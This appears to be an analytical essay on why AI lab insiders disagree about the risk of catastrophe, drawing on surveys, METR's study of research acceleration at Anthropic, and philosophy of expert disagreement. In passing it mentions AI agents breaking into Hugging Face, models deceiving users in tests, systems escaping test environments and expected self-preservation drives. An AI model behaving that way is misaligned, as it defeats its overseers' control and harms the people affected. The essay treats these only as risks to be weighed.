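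Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026 and came to lead an internal research infrastructure team. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argues that the company's good intentions distort its judgment. He believes that it selects for altruists and that Dario Amodei cares immensely about the world. His worry is about what follows from believing that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good:

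1. If that is true, there is an altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead.
2. Staying ahead then justifies compromises on safety, and the bar for any decision that risks falling behind becomes very high.
3. The case weakens if the rivals turn out to be responsible too, so the company has an incentive to think badly of them.
4. Individual employees have the same incentive, because people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may do harm.

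He supports this with Anthropic's history. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also credits it with real sacrifices, such as delaying its next big training run. But Anthropic may have changed its strategy because circumstances changed, and rivals' progress since 2021 would be a good reason to reconsider.

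Zarkesh writes that he did not realize how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left Anthropic and had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. Few people leave Anthropic, so few have gone through the same change. His testimony has the weakness he describes in others, because people who quit a job have reasons to believe they were right to quit. The people he talked to may also have had biases in common.

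If he is right, Anthropic's staff could report their beliefs faithfully and still be wrong in the same direction, mainly about whether rivals can be trusted. This would also affect their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, because anyone who expects OpenAI or China to be reckless will expect a worse outcome. A hundred colleagues who share that assumption provide much less evidence than a hundred people who reached it separately.

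### Asking staff anonymously

An anonymous survey could reach insiders who neither resign nor post publicly. AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for protections for AI whistleblowers, has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take one. It worked with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the survey, and has promised to publish a report. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and what channels exist for disclosing them.

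This survey covers insiders' willingness to speak but not their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, so even good results would not show how likely they think one is. Respondents need not name their employer, and AIWI does not compare companies, so the answers may not show whether OpenAI's staff feel less free to speak than Anthropic's. People with a grievance are also more likely to take part.

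Anonymity makes it harder to check who is answering. AIWI asks questions that only someone inside a lab should be able to answer, and looks for suspicious patterns in how people complete the form. It promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on survey completion. A nervous employee might notice the contradiction and decide not to respond.

Respondents to Anthropic's own polls on Claude gave a judgment about AI, but the company knew how each person had answered and could question them afterwards.

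### Which way the visible spread errs

Whether public statements accurately reflect the spread of insiders' estimates, meaning how widely they differ, depends on who speaks and how spread is measured. Suppose 100 people work at a lab. Ninety put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, five at 1% and five at 60%. If only the ninety feel free to talk, an outsider sees perfect agreement. If reporters quote two people at 60%, two at 1% and one at 10%, the range is correct but disagreement looks much more common than it is. The standard deviation, a measure of how far estimates typically lie from their average, is about 28 percentage points among the five people quoted and 11 among the whole staff.

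If insiders say what they think and are estimating the same event, their public estimates can understate the range of opinion among all insiders but can't overstate it. Measures that depend on how many people hold each view, such as the variance, can be too high or too low.

Public statements by current lab staff probably show too little disagreement. Fear of dismissal and loyalty to colleagues discourage staff from publicly disagreeing with their employer, and some of the strongest dissenters have already left. The error is probably largest for criticism of a company's own conduct, which is the riskiest to voice. Among all public voices, including former insiders, people with extreme views are probably over-represented, so two typical lab employees would disagree less than Kokotajlo and LeCun do.

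It is less certain whether the average insider is more worried than the public record suggests. The rush of admissions in September suggests that staff had been understating their fear, but lab employees who see little danger have had few occasions to say so and, at Anthropic, some social reasons not to. A minister can reasonably assume that insiders' views range at least as widely as their statements do, but she should not judge which view has more support by counting the statements at each end.

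## Why do people with the same access reach different estimates?

Even if every insider spoke freely and every reporter quoted them accurately, two colleagues who had tested the same unreleased models and read the same incident reports could still disagree enormously about the risk of catastrophe. Much of what their estimates depend on hasn't happened yet, so no lab has data on it.

### What access leaves open

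Access helps staff learn what current models do, such as how often the newest one finishes a week-long task, whether it tries to get round its safeguards and how much better it is than the last one. A company can also show this to outsiders. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the dangers posed by the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The assessment covered the month to 16 March, so it was four months old when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

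An estimate of catastrophe also depends on how far more capable systems will behave, whether methods that work on today's models will work on those systems, and what rivals and governments will do when something goes wrong. A simple model shows how much these questions matter. It treats the risk as the product of three probabilities:

risk = P(superintelligence arrives within a decade) × P(alignment fails, if it arrives) × P(containment fails, if alignment fails)

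Containment here means that people stop a misaligned system before it does irreversible harm. The table gives made-up figures for two insiders.

| | First insider | Second insider |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives within a decade | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Alignment fails, if it arrives | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Containment fails, if alignment fails | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Risk of catastrophe | 20% | 0.4% |

The two agree about the pace of AI, the question that access informs best, but the first thinks catastrophe is 50 times as likely as the second does. They differ fivefold on alignment and tenfold on containment, and these differences multiply. If their company's data proved that superintelligence was certain to arrive, their estimates of catastrophe would rise to 25% and 0.5%, still 50 times apart.

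Both positions are defensible. The first insider might think that a system smarter than its makers would hide its faults until it was too late. The second might think that each generation of AI systems will give enough warning of problems in the next. The company's internal data can't settle which of them is right, because nobody has built superintelligence. The model also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as bioweapons made with AI's help, which would add more probabilities to disagree about.

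### When shared evidence closes the gap

Insiders see some evidence about alignment, such as tests in which a model deceives its users, and it should change each insider's estimate. Under Bayes' rule, each insider multiplies their odds on a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose one insider puts the chance that alignment will fail at 50% and another puts it at 10%. A test then goes badly, and both think such a result is three times as likely if alignment is going to fail as if it isn't. The first insider's odds of failure go from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%, and the second's go from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. The first insider's odds are still nine times the second's. Much stronger evidence, such as a result 100 times as likely if alignment is going to fail, would bring their estimates closer, to 99% and 92%.

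Lasting disagreement among people who share access suggests that they have not seen evidence strong enough to settle the question, or that they disagree about what the evidence means. People often interpret the same evidence differently. Anthropic, for example, interpreted its models' break-ins one way in July and another in September.

The same news can even widen the gap between two people's estimates. Suppose both insiders learn that AI research has sped up, and both raise the chance of superintelligence within a decade to 0.95. The first concludes that people have less time to solve alignment and raises the chance of failure to 0.7. The second expects faster AI researchers to speed up alignment work too, which is roughly the plan Samuel Marks described at Anthropic, and keeps the chance of failure at 0.1. The first insider's estimate of the risk rises from 20% to 33%, while the second's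 barely changes, from 0.4% to just under 0.5%.

### What studies of the disagreement found

Disputes about AI risk seem to be mostly about the future. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyse interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. The models broke each guest's opinions into conclusions and supporting premises, and labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, or a value judgment.

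There were 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and dropped the 40 pairs in which both came from the same person. In 82% of the remaining 9,182 pairs, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The figure was 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships, so existential risk was by far the most polarised of the three subjects.

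The language models then identified the premises on which each pair disagreed. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. On existential risk and jobs, they mostly disagreed about forecasts and cause and effect, while values and definitions mattered more on relationships.

One of the pairs was Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks it is effectively impossible to control superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every past breakthrough, and that people will have AI assistants to filter out attacks by other AIs. Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century, with no second chance after a mistake. They differ on how fast abilities will arrive and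 whether people can recover from failures, which are the first and third factors in the model above.

If the same holds inside the labs, access mostly supplies the kind of premise that people dispute least. But podcast guests argue from largely public facts, and insiders may have private ones. The method also has weaknesses. It gave more weight to guests who stated more conclusions, and language models inferred about a third of the causal premises, which the speakers never stated, though two human coders checked the results for 30 speakers. Koçak and colleagues also stress that they studied the reasons people give in public, which may not be the reasons they hold their views.

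Discussion does not seem to remove the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier brought together forecasters who were worried about AI and others who were sceptical. After months of structured discussion, the two groups had barely changed their views. Everyone could hear the others' arguments and evidence, so a lack of shared information cannot explain most of the remaining disagreement. But the discussions took place before AI agents did much of the labs' own work, and people might change their views more on today's evidence.

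Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied which beliefs people tend to hold together. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

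| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

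Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that its users control. They tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. The other group sees advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and expects it to develop a drive for self-preservation. Safety researchers saw the most danger and also thought it was closest, since they were more likely to think that existing methods can produce AGI.

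Two insiders from different clusters would interpret the same incident differently, even after reading the same log files. When an AI system gets out of its test environment, someone who thinks of AI as a tool sees a faulty sandbox to repair, while someone who thinks of it as an agent sees a small version of what they expect a stronger system to do.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. He concluded that advocates of AI safety should explain the basic concepts better. But worry could also lead to knowledge, because people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it. Safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning.

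The survey can't show how common these views are. Only 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and they included around ten safety researchers at most, the majority of whom had been through the same fellowship programme. He also didn't ask whether the industry respondents worked at frontier labs. The finding that beliefs cluster is more reliable than the averages because it doesn't depend on the sample being representative.

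### Does access bring estimates closer together?

If access were enough to produce agreement, insiders' estimates should be closer together than outsiders'. In a February 2026 poll, 59 AI safety leaders gave a median estimate of 25% for the risk of catastrophe, and the middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nobody has published answers to the same question from the staff of a frontier lab.

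The public figures can't show whether access narrows the spread of estimates. Few current insiders have given figures in public, and most of those figures are between 10% and 25%, but these insiders chose to speak and were describing different events. The estimates of two former insiders, LeCun and Daniel Kokotajlo, are far outside that range in opposite directions.

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked, even among outsiders. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, so most gave 10% or less, well below the safety leaders' median of 25%. Some of the safety leaders may work at labs, but if most do not, access can't explain much of this gap. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, which would produce a gap even if both groups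 had the same evidence.

Insiders have a better record on timing. Field reports that the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061. He warns that results only a few years old may no longer hold, and AI has since advanced much more in line with the labs' forecasts than with the survey's. Working at a lab, or at least following one closely, seems to have helped people predict the next few years.

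Some disagreements between insiders and outsiders involve no private evidence. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, a view he wrote that he reached by looking at publicly available information. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation of AI research by the same date at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%. Its author called his guesses unstable.

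If we take Clark at his word, he had much the same evidence as Redwood's author and thought the event at least twice as likely. But what he has seen at work may have helped him judge which public evidence to take seriously. If so, access gives insiders an advantage even when they argue only from public sources, and outsiders can't tell how large that advantage is.

### Are senior staff more worried because they know more?

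Marks's remark that senior AI developers worry more than junior ones is the most direct claim that access increases worry. Senior people see more of a company's plans and incidents, so he may have noticed that the best-informed people are the most worried. If so, outsiders should worry more than the average employee does.

Seniority is a poor measure of access, however, because it correlates with too many other things. At Anthropic the most senior people include its founders, who set up the company out of concern about AI's dangers. Suppose a lab's first 50 employees joined because they feared AI and the next thousand because they found the work interesting. If the first 50 now run the lab, its senior staff will be more worried than its junior staff even if nothing they saw inside ever changed anyone's mind.

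Senior staff also spend more time with politicians and journalists who ask about extinction, and they have more personal responsibility for what goes wrong. They can voice their fears with less risk to their jobs, so they may sound more worried than junior staff without being more worried. Executives may even have less direct experience of the models than the engineers who work with them all day, in which case seniority would not indicate greater access.

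The pattern also does not hold across companies. LeCun dismissed the danger while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, about as senior as a researcher can be. Staff at Anthropic signed "Pacing the Frontier" at about three times the rate of staff at OpenAI, although both companies have strong unreleased models. Whom a company hires and what its staff hear from one another may affect their estimates more than their access does.

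A lab could separate these explanations by asking new employees for their estimates before they start and again six months later, and comparing them with people who had accepted a job but not yet begun. It could also ask staff before and after they join a project that gives them access to a stronger model. If estimates rose each time, that would be good evidence that the inside information is alarming. No lab has published such a comparison, so for now Marks's remark shows only that the senior people he knows are worried.

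### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

The closest thing to a test of access came when Anthropic let outsiders from METR, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, study the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had no such access, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

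By the end, most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Access had moved their views a long way towards what people at the labs had been saying. Mowshowitz was surprised only that others found this surprising, because insiders had been warning for months that progress was speeding up.

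But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous. The team's estimate also covers a wide range. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the analysis.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
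|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row comes mainly from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Someone who preferred one of them could conclude from the same scores that almost nothing had changed.

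Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations from METR for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Only the first explanation would weaken METR's finding much.

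METR's claim was also narrower than some reports of it. AP (2026) summarized it in one sentence, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers and was unsure how far that progress extended to open-ended work.

People inside Anthropic also disagreed about what caused the acceleration. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. These colleagues were trying to explain something that had just happened at their own company, so agreement about superintelligence, which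 nobody has observed, should be even harder to reach.

The redactions hid much of the evidence METR relied on. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR noted that much of this evidence could be read in several ways, so publishing it would have shown outsiders what the disagreement was about without settling it.

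METR also had incomplete access. Brinsa explains that its staff did not ask to try the unreleased models and worked from records and interviews. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR would have learned more from that check about whether alignment is likely to keep up with capabilities than from any measure of speed.

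METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment from the company. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Outsiders with inside access therefore face a weaker version of the pressures on employees.

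### How people at METR read the same figure differently

In October, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls and estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR's team, which had seen the private data, treated this estimate as very loose evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took it more seriously. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. She started from the doubling in overall progress and worked backwards to how much faster researchers must be working, using much the same kind of model that Redwood's author had applied to Claude Mythos Preview:

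1. If only the algorithms speed up, and not the growth in computing power for training, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms, and only labour speeds up, its speed-up has to be the square of the first figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up in labour must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, she guessed, it might need to be about ten times.

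Cotra's figure of ten is close to the staff's figure of 12, and she thought they lined up "surprisingly well". But the agreement is weaker than it looks, because the first two steps of her estimate depend on assumptions she chose for being simple and reasonable, and the third is a rough adjustment. She accepts that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. Redwood's version, which used slightly different assumptions and left out the third step, gave a figure of only 5.3.

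A similar disagreement arose at METR over an earlier figure (Kwa 2026). Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, applied standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He began by noting that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. They had the same published number and worked for the same employer, and many of them had spent years studying this question.

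### The dispute over a factor of two

METR's other publication that day concerned a judgment Anthropic had already made. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in its August risk report, stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software and that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

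METR read the private version of the report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

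Anthropic and METR disagreed much more about the conclusion than about the evidence. A difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful when reasonable analyses of similar data range from 1.1 to 2.9. But a threshold turns an uncertain quantity into a yes or a no, so two parties with almost identical estimates can end up on opposite sides of it. METR could therefore agree with Anthropic about the risk from its mid-July models and still suspect that those models had crossed the early warning threshold.

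The wording of the threshold leaves more room for disagreement. As Cotra summarises Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Two people with the same data could disagree about when AI began to contribute much, and so about which earlier period to compare with. They could also disagree about AI's share of the speed-up and about what to expect from the next model. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, as METR thought possible, twice that pace might still be less than twice its fastest earlier pace.

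Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it announced that it had done so, basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, the official responsible for such decisions, had meanwhile written that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

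## When does disagreement among experts count against trusting them?

Anthropic and METR worked from the same private records but disagreed about whether a threshold had been crossed. A minister who hasn't seen those records has to decide which of the two organizations to believe, if either. Philosophers have studied the general problem of how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, and how much their disagreement should lower her trust in all of them.

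### Five ways to choose between rival experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another while remaining a novice. Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind, and Goldman thinks it often need not be. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

1. the arguments the experts give
2. how many other experts agree with each side
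3. what third parties think of the experts, including their formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Arguments help least when the novice can't check the premises. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't tell whether it is true, either because she can't understand it or because she understands it but can't verify it. Much of what insiders know is esoteric only because it is secret. Anyone can understand the claim that an unreleased model finished a week's work in a day, but outsiders can't verify it.

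A novice can still learn something from how a dispute goes. If one expert keeps producing rebuttals and the other never answers them, Goldman thinks this is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the first expert knows more. He warns against relying on speed and polish, because experts can be coached in both. When Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, the company defended its safeguards but did not dispute the danger. That omission is some evidence for his claim, because a company with a convincing plan would have had good reason to mention it. The debate between Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis in Davos is much less useful to a novice, because each answered the other's points and they ended up agreeing about what divided them.

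An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A lab's assurance that its own model is below a risk threshold deserves some of the same suspicion as company-sponsored drug research.

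This evidence helps in choosing between two experts only if one has a stronger motive than the other. Nearly all AI insiders have one, whether it is shares in a lab, a public reputation for warning about AI or a decision to quit that they would like to have been right about. The test works best on statements that go against the speaker's interests. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and Hubinger's admission embarrassed his employer, so a minister can be slightly more confident that both are sincere, though this does not show that they are right.

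Goldman considers a bias that affects a whole field more serious, because the novice will find it in every expert she consults. He suggests that a research community competing for money might habitually overstate its evidence to outsiders. That could describe lab staff who believe only their company can be trusted, as Shaya Zarkesh says of Anthropic, and equally safety researchers, whose funding depends on others taking the danger seriously.

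Credentials give a minister little help in deciding which experts to trust about catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on neural networks, yet they disagree enormously about the danger of AI. The award certifies that both men understand the technology, but no institution certifies people as good judges of whether it will end in disaster. Appraisals by evaluators such as METR are more useful because they concern particular claims. For example, METR could tell outsiders that Anthropic's poll on Claude Opus 4.6 was weak evidence, which they could not have learned from the respondents' degrees.

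Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Someone living in 2000 cannot check a forecast of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can. If the same forecaster is repeatedly right, a novice can infer that she has some special method without knowing what it is. The inference is safer when the questions have many possible answers, because a lucky guess is then unlikely.

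Some insiders' forecasts can now be checked in this way. In January 2026 Amodei said models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of what software developers do, and by August Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production software. His forecast was close but not clearly right, because developers do more than write code. Ryan Greenblatt, an outsider, had expected a much smaller speed-up in 2026 than METR found inside Anthropic. These are good reasons to listen to insiders about what AI will be able to do in the next year or two.

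Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. If one insider puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, three years without a catastrophe have a 97% chance on the higher estimate and a 99.7% chance on the lower one, so those years barely favour the lower estimate. A good record of predicting the pace of AI is also little evidence of good judgment about whether alignment will fail or whether people could contain a misaligned system, the questions on which the two imaginary insiders with the same access differed most.

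Goldman and his successors have the novice assess the experts rather than the issue because training gives experts a large advantage over her, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains in a critique of this approach. But many people outside the AI labs have that training. Whenever a lab publishes its evidence, an outside professor of machine learning can realistically assess the issue directly, and she would waste her abilities if she only compared the insiders' motives and records.

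### Why many voices can count as one

The 1,134 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" look like much stronger evidence than one engineer's opinion, but how much stronger depends on whether the signatories reached their views independently.

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show why. When a minister learns that expert X believes a claim, she should adjust her odds on it as she would for any other evidence. If expert Y then agrees, she should multiply her odds by a second ratio, which takes X's opinion into account:

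P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false)

Suppose the minister thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1:9, that the next generation of models will be able to escape its developers' control. She hears that an insider believes this, and she thinks he would be three times as likely to believe it if it were true as if it were false. Her odds rise to 3:9, or 25%. If an equally reliable colleague reached the same view independently, her odds rise to 9:9, or 50%. A third such insider raises them to 27:9, or 75%.

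Now suppose the colleagues agree because they heard the argument from the first insider and would have found it equally persuasive if it were wrong. The ratio for each of them is 1, so the minister's confidence should stay at 25% however many of them agree. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Even someone who adopts only 40% of the insider's opinions adds no evidence if they adopt true and false ones at the same rate.

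A second expert's agreement adds evidence when that expert could have caught a mistake by the first. Goldman says the second expert could catch one by working on the question separately, such as with a different experiment, or by listening to the first expert's reasons and looking hard for flaws. METR's agreement that Anthropic had sped up is much stronger evidence than another Anthropic employee's would be, because METR's staff had not expected that result and did their own analysis, although they used Anthropic's data.

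Goldman argues against assuming that experts are independent until someone shows otherwise, because people who work in the same field are so often influenced by the same third parties. He attributes something close to this assumption to the philosopher John Pollock. In AI, the shared influences are easy to see. Anthropic's staff read the same internal reports, and the company's founders, who set it up because they feared AI, helped decide whom to hire. Public statements can also spread from one lab to another. Mikita Balesni posted the same figure as Hubinger a day after him, so a reader cannot treat the two posts as separate calculations.

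Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it, as Harvard's leading thinker did. Cohen could not believe that the members of each group had reached their view independently. Kelly concludes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and that a handful of people who reach a belief independently can be better evidence for it than millions who did not. Anthropic staff signed the statement on pacing at a much higher rate than OpenAI staff, and it is similarly hard to believe that this difference reflects a thousand independent assessments of the evidence.

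Reassuring opinions need the same discount. If ten employees call a model safe and all ten rely on one internal evaluation, the minister has evidence from only one evaluation. Disagreement inside a lab is harder to dismiss, because colleagues who read the same reports and spend time together should agree more than the evidence alone would lead them to.

### Should equals who disagree meet in the middle?

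Philosophers have also asked what experts should do when they discover that they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it. The answer affects what outsiders should conclude when insiders hear each other's arguments and keep their own views.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that peers who disagree should usually move their opinions a long way towards each other. He imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 a person and the other $45, and in past disagreements each has been right equally often. He thinks neither should stay confident in their own answer, and that the same holds for two meteorologists with equal records who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%.

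Christensen argues that the meteorologist who arrived at 55% can't use her reasons for that forecast to show that her colleague slipped up. If someone had asked her before they made their forecasts who would more likely be wrong in a disagreement, she would have said that they were equally likely to be. She knew then that her own reasons would seem convincing to her, so having them now shouldn't change her answer. To blame her colleague, she needs grounds that don't depend on the reasoning in dispute, such as knowing that he was drunk.

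Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the same position, which he calls the equal weight view, by showing that rejecting it leads to an absurd conclusion. Two friends who are equally good judges of horse races watch many races and often disagree about which horse won. If each could be 70% confident of being right in every disagreement, then after enough races each could conclude that the other was a much worse judge, even though neither had checked a single result.

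Kelly objects that the equal weight view discards the original evidence. Suppose two peers look at the same data and one gives a hypothesis 80% while the other gives it 20%. Averaging puts both at 50%, even if the data clearly supported 20% and one of them misread it. In another case, the evidence supports 30%, but the two peers misjudge it as 70% and 90%. If they follow the equal weight view, they settle on 80% and count as reasonable, although they have only averaged two mistaken estimates.

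Kelly treats a peer's opinion as one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. A mathematician who has found a correct proof should lose some confidence when a colleague rejects it, and more if the whole profession does, but the proof still counts as evidence. How much the opinions matter depends on how many there are, how independent they are and how strong the original evidence is.

Philosophers have not settled the question. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that many philosophers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who believes it seems bound to become less confident in it. *More hope for conciliationism*, which defends views like Elga's and Christensen's, acknowledges that those views have had a largely negative reception.

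This does not require AI insiders to converge, because Elga's rule applies only to people who regard each other as peers, and he thinks this is rare in deep disputes. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the care of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. An insider who sees AI as a tool and one who sees it as an agent that may resist control are in much the same position. Each can be sincere and clever and still think the other's estimate deserves little weight.

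The minister, by contrast, may have no views on related questions that would give her reason to trust any of the insiders less. Elga's general advice is to defer to an adviser in proportion to how likely she thought the adviser was to be right before hearing the answer. If she thought four insiders equally reliable, that means giving their estimates equal weight. Kelly would agree if she knew only the four numbers, because he accepts that when someone's only evidence is what other people believe, that evidence settles what it is reasonable for that person to believe.

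The two sides would advise the minister differently once the insiders published their reasons. Suppose the most frightened of the four relied on a test that her scientific adviser could see was badly designed. Kelly would let her discount that insider's estimate because the test was bad. Elga and Christensen would want a reason that doesn't depend on the disputed reasoning, such as the insider's poor record of designing tests. When a lab redacts its evidence, both sides would tell her to count opinions.

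### How large the insiders' errors must be

A simple piece of algebra turns disagreement into a minimum amount of error. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the estimates of n people, m their mean and t the correct figure. Each person's error can be split into two parts:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − t)² = (xᵢ − m)² + (m − t)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − t)

Now average over everybody. The distances from the mean add up to zero, so the last term disappears, which leaves

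average squared individual error = squared error of the mean + variance

When people estimate the same quantity, their average squared error equals the variance of their estimates (the average squared distance from their mean) plus the squared error of that mean. The squared error of the mean can't be negative, so the average squared error is at least as large as the variance. An outsider can therefore calculate a minimum for the average squared error from the estimates alone, without knowing the correct answer.

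Suppose four insiders put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 10%, 25% and 50%. These figures are invented, though public estimates cover a similar range. Their mean is 21.5%, and their root-mean-square distance from it is about 18.6 percentage points. Whatever the true chance is, the insiders' root-mean-square error is at least that large, which is nearly as much as the mean estimate.

The minimum applies only if the mean is exactly right. The table shows what happens if it isn't.

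| Correct figure | Error of the mean (points) | Root-mean-square individual error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.5 | 27.6 |
| 10% | 11.5 | 21.8 |
| 21.5% | 0 | 18.6 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 18.9 |
| 50% | 28.5 | 34.0 |

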